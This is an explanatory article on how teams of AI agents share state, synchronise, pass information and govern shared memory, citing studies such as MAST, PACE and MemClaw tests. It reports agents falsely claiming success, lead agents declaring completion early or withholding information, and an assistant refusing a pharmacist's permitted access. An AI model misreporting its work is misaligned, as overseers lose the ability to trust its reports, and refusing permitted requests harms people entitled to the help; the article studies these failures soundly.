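# Shared state, synchronisation and the declaration of success in teams of AI agents

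## What cooperating agents share, and the three decisions that follow

A team of AI agents is a group of language-model programs that work together on one task, often at the same time. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor among the several coding products that already work this way, and reports that Kimi Agent Swarm coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job. Builders use teams to work faster than a single model, which produces its text one piece after another, and to handle more text than a single model can keep in view.

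Agents don't overhear each other's work as people in a shared office do, so whatever one agent finds out stays with it until software passes it to another. Whoever builds the team must therefore decide what information each agent may read and write, when the agents synchronise their views of the work, and who may declare that the task has succeeded.

### An agent, its harness and its context

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An *agent* is a model that works on a task in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This software is called the *harness*. For example, Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it.

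*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists four necessary elements of a harness: a loop, tools that let the model perceive and change its surroundings, a way to manage what enters and leaves the model's context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions. The loop lets the model continue after its first answer, and the control makes it possible to tell whether the agent did what it reports. A case without such a control prompted the definition: an agent hit an obstacle and reported a success that never happened. Builders tend to respond to this failure by rewording the instructions, which de Macedo calls "the weakest of controls", but ordinary code that compares the report with the actual state is a better remedy.

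The text the model reads is its *context*, which contains its instructions, its own earlier output and the results of its actions so far. Other agents cannot see it. An agent reaches the world outside its context only through *tool calls*, structured requests that the harness executes. Some tool calls read without changing the environment, for example by opening a file, listing the machines in a cluster or fetching new messages. Others write, by saving a file, deleting a record or sending a message. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's author attach hints about whether the tool modifies its environment and whether repeating an identical call is safe.

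Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish private from shared state by who can change it. An agent's context and reasoning are private because only that agent can modify them directly. Anything that another agent's writes can alter belongs to the environment. This includes the agent's own mailbox, because other agents write to it.

New text is added to the end of an agent's context, and any value the agent has already read stays there unchanged. If an agent reads a setting as 5 and another agent then changes it to 7, the first agent keeps reasoning from 5 until it rereads the setting or receives a message about the change. Acting on such an outdated value is a *stale read*. Ordinary programs make stale reads too, but they usually act within milliseconds of reading a value. Yang and colleagues point out that a model may take seconds or minutes between reading and acting, while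 a tool call takes milliseconds, so another agent has time to change the value several times.

### Where teams keep what they share

The simplest arrangement is for agents to send each other messages. In Claude Code's experimental team feature, documented in Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, one session acts as the lead, or *orchestrator*, which divides the task, hands out the parts and collects the results. Each teammate's context starts with the project's standing instructions and whatever the lead wrote when creating it, but none of the lead's earlier conversation. Every agent has a mailbox file on disk, and an agent that wants to reach everyone must write to each teammate separately. However, a message is a copy that describes the work as it stood when the sender wrote it.

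Most coding teams also share the work itself, in a common file system or code repository. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler. Each agent worked on its own copy of the repository, claimed a job by putting a small text file in a shared folder, and merged its changes into the common version at the end. The agents coped with frequent merge conflicts. But when the job became compiling the Linux kernel, which could not easily be split, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a smaller accident. Two agents in separate working copies each created database migration number 267, with different contents under the same filename, and the second silently replaced the first.

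A *blackboard* is a workspace where all the agents can read and post partial results, guesses and constraints. The idea is much older than language models; *Terrarium* (2025) traces it to HEARSAY-II, an early speech-understanding system whose specialist modules worked through one central store. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) proposes a version for language models in which agents post to a public space instead of messaging each other directly. When two posts contradict each other, the agents concerned can debate the conflict in a private space.

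Files and blackboards usually serve one project. A *memory store* keeps facts for longer, so agents can look up what others learned earlier. Its typical problems arise as facts age and are copied. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists memories that reach agents with no right to see them, outdated memories that keep spreading, unresolved contradictions, and the loss of *provenance*, the record of who wrote a piece of information, when, and from what source.

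Finally, agents may act on a live system that exists apart from the team, such as a company's production database or a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines running the company's services. A builder cannot give each agent its own copy of such a system and reconcile the copies afterwards. Lyu and colleagues stress that a change takes effect the moment the agent makes it, and that the agent often has to see the effect before it can decide what to do next.

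### Two correct agents and a broken program

In an example from Yang and colleagues, agent A is adding a feature in `main.py` and needs the function `f_A` from `utils.py`. Agent B's job is to tidy up `utils.py`.

| Step | What happens | Name in `utils.py` | Name in A's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads `utils.py` and begins to plan its feature | `f_A` | `f_A` |
| 2 | B renames the function, saves the file and reports success | `func_A` | `f_A` |
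| 3 | A saves `main.py`, which calls `f_A`, and reports success | `func_A` | `f_A` |
| 4 | Someone starts the program, and it fails | `func_A` | `f_A` |

Neither agent reasoned badly, since A wrote code that fits the file it read and B did the renaming it was asked to do. B may have searched the project and found no other uses of `f_A`, because `main.py` did not call it yet. If A had finished before B started, the same search would have found the new call and B could have updated it. If B had finished first, A would have read the name `func_A` and used that. Computer scientists call simultaneous work *serialisable* when its result equals that of the same agents working one after another in some order. Neither order would have produced the broken program, so the agents' work was not serialisable. This is one of several anomalies long familiar from databases, and Meiklejohn's overwritten migration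 is another.

B only needed to tell A that `f_A` is now `func_A`. But B cannot see A's context, so it cannot know that A has read the file, let alone that A is about to rely on that function. B could announce every change to every agent, but that would fill each agent's context with news about files it will never touch. The harness is better placed to notify only the agents that have read a changed file, because it executes all the tool calls and can keep a list of who has read what. Alternatively, A could announce early on that it means to use `f_A`.

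Even if B had said nothing, A could still have avoided the problem by rereading `utils.py`, though not during step 1, when the file had not yet changed. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) states a precise condition for a safe write. Let S be the agent's record of reads, a set of pairs (g, v), where g is a file it has read and v is the version it saw. The agent may write only if, for every pair in S, v is still the current version of g. In the example, A's record contains version 1 of `utils.py`. By step 3 the current version is 2, so the harness would refuse the write and A would have to read the file again. Changes to files that A has not read would not block the write.

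The version check is still stricter than A needs. If B had only corrected a comment in `utils.py`, the version number would still have gone up, and A would have had to stop over a change that didn't affect its work. Lyu and colleagues therefore notify the agent of the change and let the model judge whether its plan still holds. A's check also can't help if B renames the function after A has finished. In that case, B must look again. A *synchronisation point* is any moment when agents exchange or refresh their view of the shared state before continuing, and each one takes time and text.

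A and B also each made a *completion claim*, a statement that the task was finished. Each claim was reasonable given the part that agent could see, but nobody had checked the two parts together. If a lead agent had combined the two reports and announced that the whole job was complete, it would have produced a *false success*, a completion claim that the state of the environment contradicts. A *verifier* is whatever checks such a claim. Here, starting the program once after both agents had saved their work would be enough. A test that A ran a minute before B's change would have passed, but it would not have shown whether the final version worked.

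Checking is also separate from *acceptance*, the decision by someone with authority to treat the task as succeeded. In existing products, an agent often has this authority. Anthropic warns that the lead in a Claude Code team may decide the team is finished before all the tasks are complete, and that teammates sometimes forget to mark finished tasks as finished, which delays everyone waiting for them. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that a single agent set to build a web browser at the software company Cursor "frequently stopped to proclaim success despite being far from it". One of Cursor's later designs had a separate agent judge whether the work was complete, but Lin's team dropped it to keep the system simple.

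The three decisions can partly substitute for one another. If B had sent a message, A would not have needed to look a second time. A test of the combined program would have caught the error without a message, but A would then have had to redo its work. A designer who does less about one decision therefore relies more on the other two.

### The MAST study of how teams fail

The most widely used catalogue of failures in agent teams is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The paper's data set holds 1,642 annotated traces, or full logs of single runs, from seven frameworks for building teams. Six experts read 150 traces using grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive categories from the material instead of fixing them beforehand. They identified 14 failure modes in three groups.

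| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | disobeying the task's specification; disobeying the agent's role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
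| Task verification | 23.5% | stopping too early; checking little or nothing; checking wrongly |

Three annotators labelled 15 traces, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa corrects for chance agreement. It equals (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the share of labels on which the annotators agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.88 is high, though 15 traces is a small sample. Cemri and colleagues used a language model to label the large data set. Its kappa against the human experts was 0.77, and 0.79 on systems that were not used to build the taxonomy. The percentages in the table therefore depend on labels assigned by a language model, and a difference of a point or two between modes means little.

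Much of the third decision appears in the table, since stopping too early, not recognising when to stop and both kinds of poor checking are all failures to judge whether the work is done. The first decision appears as information that one agent withheld or another ignored. The table has no separate entry for stale reads. Yang and colleagues overstate their role by giving stale reads and inconsistent state as the root of the whole misalignment category, which they put at 36.9% from an earlier version of the study. The largest mode in that category, at 13.2% of all failures, is an agent acting against its own stated reasoning, and a single agent working alone can do that.

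The study is also the source of the often repeated figure that agent teams fail between 41% and 86.7% of the time. The range covers six systems on different benchmarks, and Cemri and colleagues warn against comparing them. It also comes from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, which are now well out of date, so it isn't a good guide to how often teams fail today. Carlini's 16 agents, running on the later Claude Opus 4.6, produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux.

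The categories have held up better than the rates. *Ask Your Advisor* (October 2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, still sorted its failed runs by the 14 modes. The dominant errors were ignoring another agent's input and checking incorrectly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked for different people or organisations and could exchange messages but shared no files. Lead agents routinely submitted the final work while replies from other agents were still outstanding, and did so more often in larger teams. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

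Shekkizhar and colleagues still had to draw up 20 new failure modes, because MAST assumes that agents are on the same side and has no category for agents that leak or misrepresent information. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found another gap when it compared MAST with failures that developers had reported on GitHub while building and maintaining agent systems. Of those failures, 63% belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. But MAST drew finer distinctions among failures of coordination between agents than the paper's own classification did.

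## How much information agents should pass to each other

An agent that has finished part of a job could pass on anything from a single word to everything it read and did. A message is useful if the receiver makes a better decision with it than without it. A longer message isn't always more useful, because the receiver has to find the relevant part, and models tend to reason less well as their contexts grow. Whether the receiver is allowed to see the information is a separate question.

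### The options and their costs

Developers measure text in *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and they usually pay for each one. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers, describes a customer support agent that needs details of an order. The order history takes up more than 2,000 tokens, but a helper agent can read it and pass on the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. For larger research jobs, *Anthropic Context Engineering* describes helpers that use tens of thousands of tokens and return summaries of 1,000 to 2,000.

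| What the sender passes on | Rough size in tokens | What the receiver may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Thousands to tens of thousands | Nothing the sender had, but the useful part may be hard to find |
| Summary | 50 to 2,000 | Details the sender thought unimportant |
| Selected evidence | Ten or more per fact | Facts the sender didn't know were relevant |
| Answer only | A few | The evidence and reasoning behind the answer |
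| Proposed action only | One or two | The reasons for the action, and how strongly the sender favours it |

Passing full histories uses many tokens when several agents hold a discussion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates the token use of K agents that talk for T rounds, measured in multiples of the tokens one agent uses to answer independently. In the formulas, r is the share of those tokens that the agent writes rather than reads. If each agent reads only the others' latest messages, the discussion uses as many tokens as KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r independent answers. If each agent rereads every message from every earlier round, the total is KT + ½K²T(T − 1)r. For five agents, ten rounds and r = 0.2, the discussion uses as many tokens as 86 independent answers when agents read only the latest messages, and 275 when they reread everything.

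### Why exchanging estimates can be useless

Agents could also save tokens by exchanging only their estimates of the answer. Suppose agents A and B each hold one fair random bit, and the team must work out Y, the *exclusive-or* of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

| A's bit | B's bit | Y | A's estimate that Y is 1 | B's estimate that Y is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
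| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Y is 1 only when A and B hold different bits, and B's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A therefore estimates a 50% chance that Y is 1 whichever bit it holds, so B learns nothing from hearing the estimate. If A sends its bit instead, B can work out Y with certainty.

*Mutual information*, written I(Y; X), measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. In this example, I(Y; A's bit) and I(Y; B's bit) are both zero, while I(Y; both bits) is one bit. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a version with three bits, in which even knowing two leaves the probability of Y at 50%. So an agent that passed on only the facts that changed its own estimate would never send anything, although the team needs every bit.

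*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes a practical case with the same structure. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the shop delivered. Each puts the chance of a match at 50%, and they can find out whether the connectors match only by naming them.

### Sufficiency, selection and utilisation

Chu and Shen identify three requirements for a message to help. *Sufficiency* means the form of the message preserves the information the team needs. *Selection* means the sender finds and sends the relevant evidence, and *utilisation* means the receiver uses it correctly.

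They measure insufficiency as the loss that remains even if every agent reports a perfect estimate. Let S be the evidence all agents share, U all their private evidence, and P their estimates. Then

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U),

where H is the uncertainty about Y that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. In the connector example, the estimates leave Y at 50%, an uncertainty of log 2, or about 0.693 *nats* (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The connectors themselves leave none, so Δ is 0.693.

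Estimates are sufficient when the agents' observations are independent of each other once Y is fixed. Suppose three agents each read a different sensor on a machine that has a 50% prior probability of being faulty. Each sensor is right 70% of the time, and all three indicate a fault. Each agent therefore reports a 70% probability of a fault, or odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the three odds gives about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%, whereas averaging the reports would give 70%. If the agents had also seen some shared evidence, each report would include it, so the full rule divides out the extra copies.

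Chu and Shen tested these ideas on small artificial tasks for which they could calculate the best possible prediction. They mainly used two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, and limited the messages for each case to 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens. On the sensor task, combining the agents' estimates gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings. On a harder version of the connector task, which added capacity and temperature requirements, combining estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. Both models had reported their own estimates perfectly, so the 16 errors came from the form of the message. On each of nine further tasks, the larger model's measured penalty for using estimates was within 0.020 nats of Δ.

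To study how agents select what to send, Chu and Shen gave one agent a manual with a yes-or-no entry for each of K error codes, and told another agent which code to look up. If the agent with the manual must speak first, the amount of information it needs to send is proportional to K. If the other agent sends the code first, the code takes about log₂K bits and the reply takes one, for a total of seven bits when there are 64 entries. With a limit of 64 tokens, sending the code first gave the right answer in all 100 cases, compared with 74 for a fixed rule that sent as many entries as would fit. When the larger model chose which entries to send, the score was slightly lower, at 69, because it sent fewer than would fit.

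Asking first no longer had an advantage when the sender wrote the table in a compact code, because all 64 entries then fitted into one message. But packing in more entries made the message harder to use. The larger model received a whole table of 1,024 entries in fewer than 256 tokens, but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 correctly when allowed eight times as many tokens for reasoning.

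Shorter messages don't necessarily reduce total token use, either. Asking first took 28 tokens of messages per case instead of 61, but it needed three model calls instead of one. With the larger model, asking first used about 12,200 tokens in total, compared with 4,700 for the fixed rule. Asking first also depends on the agents asking. A third model, Gemma-4-E4B, failed to pass on the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and asking first gave it no advantage.

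### When every agent has the same evidence

Communication can also be useless because the receiver already has everything the sender knows. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states this as a proposition. Let X_shared be what every agent can see and X₁, …, X_K what each agent sees alone. If

I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) = 0,

so that the private evidence adds nothing about Y to what everyone has, then I(Y; H | X_shared) = 0 for any transcript H of their discussion. The agents produce the transcript from their evidence and some randomness unrelated to Y. Processing evidence cannot create information about Y that the evidence did not contain, so the transcript contains none beyond X_shared. The exclusive-or example doesn't meet the condition, because the two private bits together carry one bit of information about Y.

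The proposition assumes that no new evidence arrives during the discussion. An agent that runs a test or searches the web does gain new evidence, which may be worth passing on. The proposition also assumes an ideal reader that extracts everything its evidence implies, which no model does. A maths problem determines its own answer, for example, but a model still has to work it out, and a discussion might help it do so. Discussion uses a lot of computation, so a fair test compares it with other ways of using the same amount, such as asking one model several times and taking a majority vote, or letting it think for longer.

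Sajjadi Mohammadabadi first re-examined nine published studies of agent teams. In 123 comparisons, the team had beaten a single answer from one model, but in 53 of these it no longer beat the model once the model could answer several times and vote. Across all comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than single models on average. That average doesn't show how teams usually perform, since six of the nine studies were sceptical audits. The evidence on longer thinking comes mainly from one of the nine, by Tran and Kiela, which gave teams and single models the same number of thinking tokens. The teams in that study scored 0.7 points lower on average, close to a tie.

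*PACE* also includes a new experiment, in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 exam questions for three rounds. They got 56.7% right, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers used about 14,000 tokens per question and got 58.1% right, but the difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error. The debaters ended up unanimously wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

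Discussion should help when the evidence is split among agents. In a second task, the shared evidence pointed to the wrong candidate and the private evidence pointed to the right one. Debate scored 18.2%, compared with 1% for a vote among agents that saw the same partial evidence, and used nearly the same number of tokens. But guessing among the four candidates would have scored 25%, and a single agent with all the evidence scored 92.5% using only 777 tokens. All five agents disclosed all their private evidence in 6% of cases. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small and outdated model, so these scores are weak evidence about current models, but other models have the same problem. Chu and Shen cite HiddenBench, a benchmark on which groups with divided evidence averaged 30.1% across 15 models, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the evidence.

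### Full text against the answer alone

When two agents answer the same question differently, one can send the other just its answer or its reasoning as well. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Three copies of Qwen3-4B answered each question separately, then each revised its saved answer after receiving a message from one of the others. The researchers also had agents revise without a message, because a second attempt alone can change an answer.

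The table covers pairs in which one agent was right at first and the other wrong. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of wrong receivers that a right sender corrected. The last three give the percentage of right receivers that stayed right despite a wrong sender.

| Benchmark | Corrected: no message | Corrected: answer only | Corrected: full text | Kept: no message | Kept: answer only | Kept: full text |
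|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 6.9 | 38.8 | 80.2 | 98.3 | 80.2 | 42.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 8.2 | 38.8 | 80.6 | 92.9 | 63.3 | 34.7 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13.0 | 39.1 | 51.1 | 92.4 | 70.7 | 52.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 14.0 | 56.1 | 74.6 | 96.5 | 63.2 | 47.4 |

On all four benchmarks, sending the full text corrected more wrong answers than sending only the answer, but it also overturned more right ones. Averaging the two rates gives a rough measure of how well receivers told good advice from bad. This average hardly changed when the full text was sent, and none of the four differences was statistically clear. Including the reasoning made messages more persuasive, but it did not make receivers much better at judging them.

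Whether to include the reasoning therefore depends on how often the sender is the one who is right. On MedQA, these rates imply that sending the full text gives better results if the sender is right in more than about 48% of such disagreements. On GSM8K, the threshold is about 61%. A team that knows which agent is stronger on a topic could let that agent send its reasoning and have the others send only their answers.

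The receiver's instructions also matter. Li and colleagues told some receivers to check the message against the problem, and then their own reasoning, before deciding. On MedQA with full text, the share of right answers kept rose from 42.2% to 67.2%, but the share of wrong answers corrected fell from 80.2% to 56.9%. When both agents started wrong, messages rarely helped. Receivers of full text reached the right answer in at most 1.4% of these cases, a lower rate than agents that revised alone.

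### Exchanging only proposed actions

Agents that are working through a task together may tell each other only what they would do next. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show why such an exchange can stall. In one of their examples, Alice holds two bits, b₁ and b₃, and Bob holds b₂. Each bit is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the team must choose between action 1 and action 0. The probability that action 1 is right is

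0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose b₁ = +1, b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1. The full formula gives 45%, so action 0 is the better choice.

| Round | Speaker | Message if they exchange probabilities | Message if they exchange actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 70% | Action 1 |
| 2 | Bob | 55% | Action 1 |
| 3 | Alice | 45%, so action 0 | Action 1 |

Alice's first message reveals b₁ to Bob under either method. Bob combines it with his own bit, b₂, and arrives at 55%. If b₂ had been +1, he would have arrived at 85%. He would choose action 1 in both cases, so if he can only name an action, he sends the same message and Alice learns nothing about b₂. If he sends the probability, she can work out his bit and correct the decision. In this example, exchanging actions leads to the worse choice in a quarter of all cases, and further rounds don't help because every message repeats the first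 bit.

Exchanging probabilities works here because b₁ alone shifts Alice's estimate. Without the term 0.20b₁, her first estimate would be 50% whatever value she held, and the exchange would get stuck as it does with exclusive-or.

Probabilities also have to be *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, the actions an agent rates at 70% turn out to be correct 70% of the time. Shi and colleagues had pairs of language models solve small mazes in which each agent saw only half the map. For three of the four OpenAI models, including GPT-5, exchanging stated probabilities did no better than exchanging actions. A small program that corrected the probabilities before passing them on at least doubled the success rate after four rounds. Some of that gain was specific to these mazes, where the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule based on that fact worked about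 as well as the program.

Shi and colleagues also let two of the models send their full responses, and almost no pair solved a maze, even though one of the models, GPT-5.4-nano, could solve more than 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map. A long message can still leave out the evidence that matters, because an agent's reasoning about its half of a maze may not include the squares its partner is missing.

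### Full traces or isolated workers

Developers who build agent teams have disagreed about how much history agents should share. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argues for sharing nearly everything. In his example, a lead agent splits the job of copying the game Flappy Bird between two other agents. One misinterprets its task and builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., while the other makes a bird that doesn't match it.

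Yan's first remedy is to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages", because small details of the earlier conversation can change what a subtask means. But this isn't enough if the agents work at the same time, because every action involves decisions that nobody wrote down, such as a visual style, and neither agent can see the decisions the other is making. Yan therefore recommends a single agent that works through the task in order, with another model compressing its history into the main events and decisions if the task is very long.

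Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published a day later, argues for isolated workers. A lead agent sends several subagents to search for different things, each in its own context, and they return only condensed findings. With Claude Opus 4 leading and Claude Sonnet 4 searching, the team did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. For one question, the agents had to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team succeeded by splitting up the list, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

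The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic estimates that single agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams about 15 times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the team's advantage may therefore come from the extra tokens rather than isolation, a confusion that *PACE* warns about.

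The two positions are closer than they look, since Anthropic also considered teams a poor fit for most coding work and for tasks where all the agents need the same context. Subagents that only search can't make conflicting changes, but they still need detailed instructions. When the lead agent wrote only a short request to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis and two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

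Anthropic's later guide recommends dividing work by the context it needs. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons for each choice. When Anthropic instead divided software work among a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) revised the earlier advice. Cognition now uses teams in which only one agent makes changes while others contribute ideas and criticism. How much context the agents share depends on the helping agent's job. A code reviewer works best with none of the writer's history, since it can look up what it needs and doesn't inherit the writer's assumptions. Cognition's reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each change that Devin proposes. But when a weaker model asks a stronger one for advice, Cognition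 gives the stronger model a copy of the weaker one's full context. In Chu and Shen's terms, the weaker model is bad at selection, so it is safer to let the stronger one decide what matters.

A shared store also lets the receiving agent choose what to read. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* recommends shared state for agents that build on each other's findings. In November 2026, Anthropic described a team of 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Software can check every step of such a proof, and Yan notes that earlier demonstrations of large teams, such as the C compiler, also had a simple test of success. For ordinary software, he still lists as unsolved the problem of how an agent should tell the others about a discovery that should change their work.

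## Who may read and write shared memory

An agent that reads a shared store may find information that it has no right to see or that is no longer true. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that current agent frameworks either let every agent read all the memory or give each agent a store that no other agent can read. A middle course would let a project manager agent read summaries of a developer agent's work but not the code changes themselves. This requires the software to check which agent is asking and record where each memory came from.

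### The steps of a governed read

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* divides a read into five steps: find candidates, filter them by policy, pick the current version, attach provenance, and deliver the result. Suppose a support agent needs to know where to send a replacement order, and the store holds three memories about the customer.

| Memory | Writer | Who may read it | Status |
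|---|---|---|---|
| Ship to 12 Mill Lane | Sales agent, March | Whole organisation | Replaced in June |
| Ship to 4 Quay Street | Support agent, June | Whole organisation | Current |
| Customer disputes the invoice sent to 4 Quay Street | Finance agent, June | Finance team | Current |

The candidate search compares meanings, so it finds all three memories. The policy filter removes the finance team's note about the invoice dispute, because the support agent isn't on that team. The version step removes the old address, Mill Lane. The store then labels the remaining memory with its writer, date and source, and delivers it to the agent's context. A plain search by meaning has only the first and last steps, so it would also have returned the note and the old address.

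The policy filter has to cover the whole store. If the software fetches the 20 best matches and then removes the forbidden ones, a permitted memory in 21st place never reaches the agent. *Cross-agent memory sharing*, a guide to the database company Neo4j's memory product, warns developers about this problem. *AIM* (2026) instead applies the access rules inside the search index, so one user's private memories cannot come up in another user's search.

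### Scopes and the rule for reading

The policy filter relies on each memory's *scope*, which states who may see it. An agent-local memory is visible to one agent, a team-shared memory to a defined group, and a tenant-global memory to a whole customer organisation, or *tenant*. A restricted memory has its own explicit policy. The rule for reading is that no agent receives a memory that its identity does not entitle it to. In symbols,

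w ∈ r ⟹ auth(a, s, G),

where r is everything agent a receives from a read, w is any memory in r, s is the scope of w, and G is the organisation's set of policies. The right-hand side is true if G entitles agent a to see memories with scope s.

A store that always returned nothing would satisfy this rule, so a useful test also counts the permitted memories that an agent asked for and did not get.

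Write access needs its own rules. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) uses three roles. Owners control the whole workspace, stewards can edit its contents and task specifications, and viewers can ask questions and add their own data without changing the shared version. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates permission to write from the decision about which of an agent's notes should become lasting team knowledge.

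### Measurements on a working service

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports tests of MemClaw, a commercial memory service, run with a test program called ArgusFleet. Three of the five authors work at the vendor, Caura.ai, and the same group built both the service and the tests. They did not compare MemClaw with any other system, so the results cannot show whether it is better or worse than the alternatives. They did report several faults in MemClaw.

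| Failure mode | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A memory reaches an agent with no right to see it | 164 searches for secrets that the searcher may not see | 72 returned the secret |
| Agents keep using outdated memories | Repeated searches for 8 newly written facts | The first search found each one |
| Contradictory memories remain side by side | 200 pairs of contradictory writes | The service recorded a replacement in 98 |
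| Nobody can trace a memory to its origin | 50 chains of four memories, each derived from the one before | The test rebuilt all 50 |

Each chain in the provenance test recorded an invented incident, from an observation through a hypothesis and a fix to a final check. ArgusFleet followed the links back from the last memory and identified the correct writer at every step. It had to stay at eight writes a second, because MemClaw rejects writes above ten a second and earlier runs had lost links that way. A busy team would have to resend rejected writes to keep its chains complete.

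The leak test used four teams of six agents. One agent in each team wrote one secret for its team and one for itself alone, and all 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets. Besides the 72 leaks, the searches missed the secret in 4 of the 28 cases where the agent was entitled to see it. In a separate test, agents made 80 searches for other teams' facts and found none, so the leak rate seems to depend heavily on the test.

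Agents can also fetch a memory directly if they know its identifier. MemClaw gives each agent a trust level. Level 1 lets an agent write to its own team's memory, level 2 also lets it read other teams' memories, and level 3 also lets it write to them. A level 1 agent still fetched another team's memory this way. The service had correctly identified the agent, but the code for direct reads checked only that the memory belonged to the agent's organisation. The developers fixed this the next day. In a repeat test, the service refused all 36 forbidden reads and allowed all 36 permitted ones.

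Neo4j documents a similar gap in its product: one kind of message search accepts a session identifier but does not filter by it. A recorded scope protects entries only if every way of reading the store checks it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with simulated users in which searches of a shared pool returned other users' entries. Using separate stores, filtering by owner, and checking who owned the returned text each stopped the leak.

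MemClaw had trouble with contradictions because of the order in which it ran two checks. A duplicate filter examined each write before it was stored, and a contradiction detector ran afterwards. If one agent writes that the billing service runs in region A and another writes that it runs in region B, the two sentences are almost identical. The filter therefore often rejected the second write before the detector ran, which left the old value in place. It rejected 206 of 400 writes, partly because the wording in the test was repetitive. When both writes were stored, the detector marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. The paper suggests running the detector first when a write gives its subject, property and value separately.

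### Leaving access decisions to a model

Software can enforce a scope exactly, but some rules depend on relationships and circumstances that are hard to list in advance. *GateMem* (2026) tests how well a language model applies such rules when one assistant serves many people from a shared memory. In the medical part, for example, a relative may be told the time of an appointment but not the laboratory results.

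| Memory method, with GPT-5.4 on medical cases | Permitted questions answered correctly | Access tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | 91.4% | 10.4% |
| Search for relevant entries | 64.8% | 25.0% |
| Search that also uses the access policy | 37.1% | 10.9% |

Adding the policy to the search more than halved the access failures, but it also made the assistant much less useful. In one benchmark example, the assistant refused to show a pharmacist a medication list the pharmacist was entitled to see. Across six models, no method did well on all three of usefulness, access control and deletion requests.

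### Settling contradictory writes

When two agents write different values for the same fact, the simplest rule is that the latest write wins. This rule needs no judgement, but a later mistake erases a correct value. *Supersession* also makes the newer value current, but it keeps the older one, marks it as outdated and links the two, so that someone can trace and reverse the change. Neither method takes into account which claim has better evidence. A language model could judge the evidence, but its verdict may change with the order of the claims, and nobody can replay the decision exactly.

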